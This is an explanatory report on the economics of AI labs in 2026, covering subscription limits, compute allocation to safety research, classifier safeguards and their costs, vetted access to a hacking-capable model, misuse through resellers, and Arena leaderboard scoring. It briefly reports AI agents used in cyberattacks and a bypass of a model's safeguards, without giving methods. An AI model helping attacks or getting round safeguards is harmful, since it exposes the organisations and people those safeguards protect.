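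Eighteen days later, OpenAI launched a $500 subscription with its fastest service and said that the $200 plan would include half as much use of Work and Codex from the end of October (Constantin 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). It promised not to bring back the five-hour limit for $200 subscribers. Over 35 million people were building with Work and Codex each week, about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so the change affected a small share of users, who use a lot of compute.

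The halving would have ended the $200 plan's bulk discount. Subscribers to that plan got 20 times the usage of the $20 plan for 10 times the price. The $100 plan, which OpenAI had advertised as having 5 times the usage of the $20 plan, gave no discount.

Subscribers saw the halved limits as a price rise. In a comment collected by TokenPlans, one wrote, "Same price, half the usage, feels like a price increase in disguise." On October 29 OpenAI gave way and doubled limits on its $100, $200 and $500 plans, telling $200 subscribers that their usage would stay the same (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). For them, the doubling seems to have cancelled the halving. OpenAI hasn't published the exact allowances, but if the old multiples still applied, $100 subscribers now get the bulk rate too, and only $20 subscribers pay the full rate.

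OpenAI credited its customers' feedback. Complaints alone probably wouldn't have been enough if the servers had still been full, as they were in September, so the company must have found capacity by opening new data centres, running more efficient models or taking it from other users. In the same notice, Sottiaux promised further efficiency gains that would make subscribers' allowances last longer.

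Anthropic had already dropped several planned cuts of its own under similar pressure. But Megalaa and colleagues point out that a lab can also change how many credits it charges per token without telling anyone. A public record of tier changes therefore leaves out any unannounced ones, which are also less likely to provoke a backlash.

### Dividing chips between customers and research

Customers compete for chips with one another and with the lab's own researchers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that the company allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. But the same filing warns that if the company's needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that doesn't suit them.

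Gan, an economist, calculates from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% to 38% of Anthropic's spending on compute. If subscriptions use 40% of that, they take roughly 11% to 15% of all compute spending. Ending every subscription would free a useful amount of compute for research, but most of it already goes to other uses. Safety work received about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026 for which Anthropic published figures.

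Gan models whose computing a lab should cut if it wants to do more safety research. At the start, 50% of the computing goes to making models more capable, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The total doubles every six months. The lab is 18 months away from AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, and there is a 75% risk that people lose control of AI along the way. The timetable and the risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results follow from that scenario and are not predictions.

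Both customers and capability research have diminishing returns in the model. The value customers get rises with the square root of their computing. If their share falls from 45% to 35.2%, they lose 22% of their computing but only

1 − √(35.2 / 45) = 11.5%

of the value. The speed of research at a given level of capability also rises with the square root of computing, so halving the research share slows it to 71% of its former pace. Because the lab's total computing keeps growing, the last model arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18.

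Taking the computing for safety work from customers does not change any release date. Taking it from capability research delays each later model, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait. When customers lose the same 11.5% and more of the safety work is done early, the modeled risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without delaying any release.

Which group should give up computing depends mainly on how much customers gain when the research race is over. If customers could use all the computing that researchers then release, they lose a lot with each month of delay, so they are better off giving up some computing now. If they could use none of it, capability research should give up some too. The answer changes at a customer share of 63.5% after the race.

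The answer also changes if research already takes more than about 64% of the computing. Gan argues that Anthropic is past that point, because at least 73% of its spending on computing goes to something other than serving paying customers. But that share includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so research's share could be lower.

In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models labs that compete to arrive first. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to research, and customers get the rest. Raising the research share from 50% to 51% brings the last model forward by only 0.11 months, or about three days, but each lab still wants those days because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market. Because the paper sets the contest's strength so that labs choose 50%, it can't be used to measure how hard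 real labs are racing.

Neither of Gan's papers includes customer revenue, which real labs need to pay for chips. If Anthropic had cut its customers' computing by 22% in the second quarter of 2026 and its revenue had fallen in proportion, by about $2.5 billion, its $0.97 billion operating profit would have become a loss of about $1.6 billion. On SemiAnalysis's figures, taking the same amount of computing from subscribers alone would have cut their use by a little over half but reduced revenue by only about 5%, or some $0.6 billion. A lab that wants more chips for research but still needs revenue will therefore look first at cutting computing for its flat-rate plans.

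## How prices and access rules affect misuse and safeguards

Cheap AI helps attackers as well as ordinary customers. The safeguards that stop attackers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, so a lab with thin margins has a financial reason to keep them minimal. A lab can also offer its most dangerous capabilities only to customers it has checked, but it is hard to tell whether the lab is doing this to prevent misuse or to save chips.

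### What a low price is worth to an attacker

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about software that directs an AI agent to find and exploit weaknesses in an organisation's systems. Security teams originally used such software to test their own defences.

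*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers work quickly and at low cost by combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents are also easy to detect for now because they make so many attempts.

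The price of a model matters most for attacks that rarely succeed. Suppose an attack works on one organisation in a thousand and earns $5,000 when it does. A thousand attempts make a profit of $4,000 if each costs $1, but lose $5,000 if each costs $10. Someone with a single valuable target would hardly notice the difference. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent found a way in after 90 minutes. That much model use costs less than a dollar at the 58 cents an hour in Anthropic's coding example.

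Higher prices at the leading labs would therefore do little to stop attacks like these, especially because attackers have alternatives. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that older open models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many groups. Better attack software may also explain part of the rise, since attackers use it with the cheap models.

### Resold access and fake accounts

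Flat-rate plans give resellers an unusually large discount. SemiAnalysis estimated in June that a $200 Claude plan allowed $8,000 of use at API prices, so a reseller paid 2.5 cents per dollar of use. Reselling all of it at a fifth of the API price would have brought in $1,600. On the October figures for the largest models, the reseller's cost rose to 7 or 8 cents per dollar, still well below the 20 cents charged at that resale price. The lab sees only the reseller's account, so it may be subsidising a customer it has already banned.

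The best-documented case of account fraud involves rival labs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs do it legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

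That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Per-account limits would therefore have done little, and Anthropic instead looks for similar requests across many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly to the accusations. Anthropic competes with all of them and used the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it had an interest in making the problem look serious. But OpenAI has complained too, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got past its access restrictions to collect model outputs, according to Just Security.

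Low prices probably weren't the main cause of the fraud. Even at 10 cents each, 16 million exchanges would cost $1.6 million, about 1% of the estimated computing cost of training Gemini Ultra in 2023. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so these labs couldn't buy access directly. Anthropic also says the resellers use its API and cloud platforms, so the case is weak evidence that subsidised subscriptions encourage misuse.

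Anthropic responded with stricter checks on education accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters used most. Labs also want to win students and startups before they settle on a product, and some of these customers will go elsewhere if signing up takes too long.

### How much a filter costs to run

A lab can also check what customers ask for. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block exchanges that seem to be about making weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic writes rules describing harmful and harmless topics, uses another model to generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

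*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts on the first prototype, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, while Claude without it blocked 14%. It increased the computation needed for each request by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is imprecise because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The false-refusal rate was higher, at about 1.74%, when Sharma and colleagues used the same methods to cover biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well.

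Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter much cheaper by checking traffic in two stages. In an intermediate design, a small model read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a second model that cost three times as much. If the small model costs 1 unit, the total is

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3

and the small model accounts for 77% of it. The final design replaced the small model with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to

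0.055 × 3 = 0.165

or about an eighth as much. That matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new filter flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic calls this an 87% improvement on the original 0.38%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073%, so the new design reduced refusals by about a third. The new filter was also harder to defeat, with 0.005 serious failures per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older filter.

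### How safeguards enter the margin

Both costs reduce what a lab earns from a request. If the customer pays p, the request costs c to serve, the filter adds a share k to that cost, and a share f of requests are wrongly refused at a cost of L each, the lab's average profit on a request is

p − c(1 + k) − fL

The extra computing for safeguards matters more when the lab's margin is low. At a 75% margin, a 23.7% overhead costs about 6 cents per dollar of API sales and lowers the margin to 69%. At a 40% margin, it costs about 14 cents and lowers the margin to 26%. A 1% overhead costs less than a cent in either case.

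On a flat-rate plan, the subscriber pays nothing extra for the filter, so the lab bears the cost. The older filter's 23.7% overhead would have lowered the break-even point of June's $200 Claude plan from 10% utilisation to 8.1%. If a lab is already using all its chips, that overhead also means it can serve 19% fewer requests, and it loses the revenue from them.

L, the cost of a false refusal, is harder to estimate because most of it comes from customers who leave. If one false refusal in a hundred drives away a subscriber worth $120, the average cost is $1.20. The table applies that guess and a 75% margin to a short chat request worth 2 cents at API prices and to the 52-cent research paper summary from earlier.

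| | 2-cent chat request | 52-cent summary |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a filter | 1.5 cents | 39 cents |
| Computing, older filter | 0.12 cents | 3.1 cents |
| False refusals, older filter | 0.46 cents | 0.46 cents |
| Computing, newer filter | 0.005 cents | 0.13 cents |
| False refusals, newer filter | 0.06 cents | 0.06 cents |

On these assumptions, the older filter reduces the profit on the chat request by more than a third, mostly through false refusals. It reduces the profit on the long summary by about 9%, nearly all of it from the cost of computing. The newer filter reduces profit by about 4% on the chat request and 0.5% on the summary. A lab that answers many short questions should therefore care most about false refusals, while one that sells long coding sessions should care more about the filter's computing cost.

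The average false-refusal rate also doesn't show who is affected. A customer who sends 600 requests a month would get about two false refusals a month with the older filter and about one every three months with the newer one. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would have more reason to cancel than most subscribers. A model can also lose votes on public rankings because of false refusals.

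### From Mythos Preview to Fable

Filters for hacking are harder to build than filters for chemical weapons because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company gave access only to a few dozen organisations that build or protect widely used software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

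Two months later Anthropic released the next version under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as safe for general use because Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead when a request touches on certain dangerous topics. Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards removed, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

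Anthropic set Fable's safeguards strictly so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. It said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. The 0.05% figure for the weapons filter counts single requests, so the two rates aren't comparable. If a session has 20 requests and each is equally likely to trigger the safeguards, a 5% rate per session means about 0.26% per request. Some of the sessions that triggered the safeguards presumably did involve dangerous requests. A customer who gets an answer from Opus is also less likely to leave than one who gets no answer.

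Safeguards can also lower test scores. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's results show Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The two models share the same weights, but the safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. paddo also criticises Anthropic for quietly passing Fable 5's hardest tasks to Opus. Anthropic had announced the use of Opus at launch, but customers could still be surprised by which tasks it affected.

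Weak safeguards can also be expensive. Soon after the June launch, the US government imposed export controls because of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they had returned by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day that quarter. If Fable accounted for a tenth of that, Anthropic lost about $13 million in revenue each day the model was unavailable, which would be enough to pay for extensive filtering.

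### Was Anthropic short of chips?

Anthropic had commercial reasons to limit access to Mythos Preview in April. Weeks earlier, it had tightened Claude's limits at busy times because demand exceeded capacity. Once participants had used their credits, it charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times its price for Opus, which suggests the model was expensive to run. Limiting access also made the model harder for rivals to copy, two months after Anthropic had accused three of them of copying its models.

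A shortage of chips explains why Anthropic would offer Mythos Preview to few customers, but not why it chose those particular ones. A lab that only wanted to save chips could have sold the model to whoever paid most, or offered it to everyone at a very high price, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Anthropic instead gave free use to organisations that could fix software. Outside testing also showed that the danger was real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to break through a small simulated company network that the institute uses for testing.

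At a 75% margin, $100 million of free use would cost Anthropic $25 million, which is small next to its $11.56 billion of revenue that quarter. Even a lab short of chips could easily have afforded that, so the free use is limited evidence that Anthropic had chips to spare.

The June release doesn't show which explanation is right either. By then Anthropic had built its new safeguards, but it had also rented more computing capacity from SpaceX and cut the price to $10 and $50, so a wider release fits both explanations. Safety concerns and a shortage of chips probably both limited the release in April.

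The split between Fable and Mythos is much better evidence of a safety motive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says they are the same model and lists the same prices for both, $8 and $40. They should cost about the same to run, with Fable slightly more expensive because of its filters. Keeping a bank or a hospital off Mythos wouldn't save chips, because the customer could send the same work to Fable.

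### Checking the customer

Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that, since November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, while Fable 5.2 is open to everyone eligible. Vetting lets a lab sell the full model to customers whose work a filter would hinder. It also gives customers more to lose by breaking the rules, because an approved organisation can lose its access and reputation, while an anonymous subscriber can lose little more than a month's fee.

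Vetting a small customer can cost a lab more than the customer pays. Two hours of staff time at $75 an hour comes to $150, which is more than a year's revenue from a subscriber who pays $120, but trivial beside a $100,000 contract. Without a cheaper way to check people, a lab that vets customers for safety will mostly approve large organisations, much as it would if it wanted only the most profitable buyers. Small security firms and independent researchers, who also find serious weaknesses, could be left without access.

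OpenAI tried to reduce this problem with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it opened in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams. OpenAI made GPT-5.3-Codex widely available but redirected requests to a less capable model when they looked like risky security work. Verified users could avoid the redirection. In April it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security requests.

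Anthropic began by approving a small group of organisations and OpenAI by verifying individuals, but each now sells a restricted version of its models to everyone and a less restricted one to people it has checked. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders, though proof of identity is weaker evidence of good intentions than a record of protecting other people's systems.

Neither approach works for a company that publishes its model's weights, since anyone can then run the model without the company's filters or customer checks. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accused of copying Claude, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*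 (The Next Web, 2026).

The model therefore passed 81% of the test's tasks instead of 90.5%, which doubled its failures. Its predecessor had passed only 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Anthropic had warned that models built by copying Claude were unlikely to keep its safeguards. Moonshot did add a safeguard of its own, but the new model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

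| Safeguard | Cost to the lab | Effect on legitimate security work |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that refuses | Computing on every request, and customers who leave | Blocks some of it |
| Filter that passes requests to another model | Computing on every request, partly offset if the other model is cheaper | Gives weaker answers to some of it |
| Vetted access | Staff time for each applicant | Allows more of it, but only for approved users |
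| Removing training material | Preparing the data, with nothing extra per request | Makes the model weaker for everyone |

Removing the material doesn't seem to have hurt Kimi's general performance much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi led the open-weight models in early December on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. A lab that sells access to its models through its own servers has less reason to copy Moonshot, because security companies pay for the skills that Moonshot removed. Anthropic, for example, has kept those skills in Mythos.

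## How a leaderboard rank is calculated and what it is worth

In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena's text ranking and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. On the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable was first and Carbon fourth. The two can rank models differently because Arena asks people which answers they prefer, while Artificial Analysis gives models tests and marks their answers.

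### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena reveals the names of the two models only after a user votes for one of their answers. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes don't count if people already know which models they are comparing, and that the site draws a new pair after every vote.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and predicts the result of any match from the gap between two scores. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes is

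P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two models have equal scores, each has a predicted win rate of 50%. The higher-scored model's predicted win rate is 64% with a gap of 100 points and 91% with a gap of 400. These predictions depend only on the gap, so they would stay the same if Arena added 500 points to every score.

Software then finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely. Suppose model A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 65 of 100. The first two results each suggest a gap of about 70 points, which would put A 141 points ahead of C and give it 69% of their votes. A got only 65%, so no set of scores fits all three results. The best fit puts A 60 points ahead of B and B 60 points ahead of C, which predicts 58.5%, 58.5% and 66.5% for the three matchups.

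Voters can also declare a tie, and in older Arena data more than a third of votes were ties. The basic model predicts only wins and losses, so the usual method counts a tie as half a win for each side.

Arena can also adjust for style, since voters may like an answer for its length or layout. A model that wins 55% of its votes against a rival is 35 points ahead. If Arena estimates that greater length and heavier formatting account for 15 of those points, the adjusted gap is 20.

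Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let new and leading models appear more often than others and require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it gets a place on the leaderboard. Arena gives votes from more frequent pairings less weight so that the extra matches don't distort the scores. For example, if one pairing came up three times as often as the others, each of its votes might count for a third as much.

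### The ranking of 23 November 2026

The Chinese site IT之家 republishes Arena's rankings every week. These are some of the models on the text ranking it published on 23 November, with the share of votes the first-place model should win against each.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Expected share for first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
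| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 | 53.0% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 53.4% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 1488 ±4 | 44,364 | 55.6% |

Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable 5.2 means it should win about 53% of the votes between them. It should win about 55% against Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which was joint eighteenth with 1490 points. If a third of votes are ties, and each tie counts as half a win, 53% is roughly 37 wins for Carbon, 30 for Fable and 33 ties in every 100 votes.

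Hardly anyone would notice a difference that small. Someone who tried both models on 20 requests and picked a winner each time would have about a 30% chance of preferring Fable overall. It would take around 800 votes between the two to distinguish the gap clearly from chance.

The figure after each score is a 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true score probably lies. Halving the interval takes about four times as many votes. A model with the minimum of 1,000 votes would have an interval of about ±22 points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place.

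Arena uses these intervals to calculate the best and worst rank each model could have. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its own highest. Fable 5.2 could plausibly score from 1494 to 1512. Only Carbon, at 1517 or more, and Argon, at 1515 or more, are clearly ahead of it, so it could be third. At worst it could be tenth or lower. Neon, in third place, has a range of 1504 to 1522, so it could be anywhere from first to about tenth, and Carbon could be as low as third.

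New models may also look better than they are. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study that compared several ranking methods. Bradley-Terry was accurate when models had played similar numbers of matches, but it could overrate a newer model when the numbers were uneven. Glicko, a method from competitive gaming, gave the most consistent results. Arena's reweighting is meant to deal with uneven numbers of matches, and its intervals at least show that a score is uncertain.

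Scores often drop slightly after a model's debut. IT之家 reported on 3 August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had entered the text ranking in fifth place with 1496 points. By 23 November it was twenty-sixth with 1484. Argon fell from 1525 to 1520 and Opus 5.5 from 1509 to 1506, although Kimi K3 rose by 3 points. These few cases fit the Michigan finding, but chance could also explain them, because models that get attention at launch are more likely to have started with a lucky run of votes. Qwen's 12-point drop corresponds to less than two percentage points of the vote, but together with the arrival of newer models it moved Qwen down 21 places.

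### A ranking built from tests

Artificial Analysis scores models on tests rather than asking the public. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that is a weighted average of each model's results on nine sets of tests. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter. In one coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, models change real software projects and are marked on whether the maintainers would accept the changes. This test makes up 15% of the index, so a model that gains 10 points on it gains 1.5 points overall.

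Most of the models near the top of Arena's text ranking also have a score on the index.

| Model | Arena text place | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 65 |

Artificial Analysis published the scores for Carbon and Opus in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Neon's in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) and Fable's in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Argon's score is from October, but the scores for Carbon and Opus have each changed by only a point since then.

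The two rankings differ most clearly on Argon and Fable. Argon leads by 17 points on Arena, enough to win about 52% of the votes between them. Fable leads by 15 points on the index, a large gap on a scale where 5 points separate first from fourth. Both rankings can be right, because an Arena voter with an everyday question may be equally happy with either answer, while the index has many long tasks that weaker models fail.

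Arena's own rankings disagree in the same way. On 23 November, Fable 5.2 ranked seventh for text but first for agent work and for building websites. Its 55-point lead over Carbon in website building means it should win 58% of votes between the two. SemiAnalysis's *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore each advertise a first place in the same week.

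The choice of tests also affects the gap between models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index in October, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. About 60% of the new index uses questions or answers that the public can't see, which are harder for labs to train on.

A model's rank also depends on how long it is allowed to think. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task cost ten times as much. At the lowest setting, it would have been a point behind Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, at full effort. Arena's voters may care less about extra thinking. Neon entered the text ranking with 1513 points at its "high" setting, and a week later IT之家 reported 1512 points at the more thorough "xhigh" setting.

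Fable 5.2 took first place on the index at full effort, averaging 44 minutes and $26.54 per task at API prices, the highest cost in its comparison group. One task costs more than a month of the $20 Claude Pro plan, so Anthropic could hardly offer those subscribers much of that performance. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at a small fraction of the cost. Artificial Analysis publishes prices beside its scores, and a company that pays by the token may care more about Sol's price than Fable's rank.

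A lab can take first place before most customers can use the model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced Carbon's lead on October 28, when Google had opened it only to selected users, at half price. Arena has a stricter rule: a lab that wants a place on the public ranking before release must promise that everyone will get access within two weeks.

### What a high place buys

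Labs behave as if rank matters. OpenAI, for example, tends to update its models soon after losing first place. No published study seems to have measured how a higher rank affects a lab's revenue, share price, funding or hiring. A good test would compare models that narrowly took first place with models that narrowly missed it. When the gap is within the margin of error, which model comes first is largely luck, so a difference in sales afterwards would probably come from the rank itself. Comparing sales with rank wouldn't work, because a better model improves both.

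A company can attract many users without a high rank. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but OpenAI had no model in the top ten of Arena's text ranking on 23 November or, according to IT之家, the week before. Most of the work on OpenRouter also went to models that scored well below the best. These figures don't rule out a smaller benefit from rank, since OpenAI might have even more users if it were first.

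Google's choice of model for its own app suggests that Arena rank isn't its only concern. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google replaced Argon with Neon in the Gemini app in November. Neon was one place lower on Arena's text ranking, but it was cheaper and scored 11 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Google may have been trying to rank higher on that index, or it may just have wanted a better model for the money.

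The most visible benefit of a high rank is press coverage. The page title of Constantin's article mentions Neon's third place on the index, and AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) lists several placings that Google cited at launch, including first places on tests of legal research, tax work and office automation. 杨's *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026) is entirely about Google taking the top three places on Arena. Such coverage is free advertising, though nobody has shown how many subscriptions it sells.

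New customers often don't get the advertised model, since Google's and Anthropic's cheaper plans don't include Carbon or Fable. A lab can still gain if people who read about its best model sign up for a cheaper one, much as a car company's racing team can help sell family cars. The lab then gets the publicity without having to serve its most expensive model to everyone.

The publicity may not last long. Opus 5.5 took first place on Arena's text ranking on September 27 and lost it to Argon four days later, 杨 reports. Argon held it for about four weeks before Carbon took over.

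Rank may matter more to investors and managers than to ordinary users. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says most people who use chatbots have probably never heard of Arena, but it is "a big deal" to chief executives, investors and researchers. The article gives no figures to support this, but it is plausible, since a manager choosing among a dozen models may try only the top few.

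### How Arena makes money

Labs pay Arena, which is evidence that they value what it offers. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in 2025, and launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, in September of that year. Labs can use it to test a model on Arena's users before release, and other businesses can use it to compare models for their own work. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says customers pay according to how many matches, votes and prompts they use.

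This service's annualised revenue was $30 million around the start of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). By June it had reached about $100 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, about 31 times June's annualised revenue.

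We can't infer what rank is worth from the payments, because a lab may be buying feedback that helps it improve a model. The payments are also small for this industry. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so in 13 hours it took in as much as all of Arena's customers were paying in a year.

Arena earns more when labs test more models. Its chief executive has acknowledged that the revenue isn't recurring, since customers pay for what they use and can stop. Sacra thinks much of the early revenue came from a small number of labs and large companies, so Arena could lose a noticeable share of its income if one big lab left.

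Arena has a conflict of interest because it ranks the companies that pay it. Credit-rating agencies have the same problem, since bond issuers usually pay for the ratings. Sacra warns that Arena could lose the public's trust if people even suspected that paying customers got higher ranks.

Arena says places on its leaderboard can't be bought. It applies the same method to every publicly released model, whether or not the lab is a customer, and under its rules a lab can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena said in its October funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Arena also has a strong commercial reason not to sell places, because labs would have little use for a ranking nobody believed.

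That reason counts more against outright bribery than against rules that suit big customers. A lab can benefit from paying even if Arena doesn't change anyone's score, because the lab can use private tests to learn what Arena's voters like before its model goes on the public ranking.

Arena's investors are another possible source of bias. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, which led the October round, have also invested in AI labs, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names none of the leading labs among Arena's own investors.

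*Arena-Rank*, which Arena published under its former name, LMArena, provides the code that calculates the scores, so anyone can test the method on the votes Arena makes public. But Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the whole current ranking. Artificial Analysis isn't entirely separate from the labs either. In November it launched a test in partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it also ranks.

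## How competition for rank changes the models that ship

A lab can improve its rank by building a better model, but it is easier to test many versions and publish only the one that scores best, or to train a model to give the kind of answer that voters like. Both methods can change what customers get, because the lab often sells the version that won the votes.

### Picking the luckiest version

A model's first score on Arena depends partly on luck. If a lab tests several equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, that score belongs to the luckiest version. When the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gain over the average score is their standard deviation times a number that grows slowly with the number of versions.

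| Versions tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average | Gain at 1,000 votes each | Gain at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 15 points |

The gains in points are based on an assumed confidence interval of ±22 points at 1,000 votes, or a standard deviation of about 11. In the November 2026 ranking, 24 points separated first place from seventh.

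Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some labs were testing on this scale. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,800 matches from Arena's site and looked for unreleased models. They counted 27 from Meta, all in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10, the startup Reka had one and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 in Arena's separate ranking for questions about images.

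The top-ranked model on the leaderboard changed twice within a week in November 2024. An experimental Gemini model led on November 14, a new version of GPT-4o on November 20, and another Gemini model on November 21. Training a large model takes more than a week, so Google probably had several versions ready.

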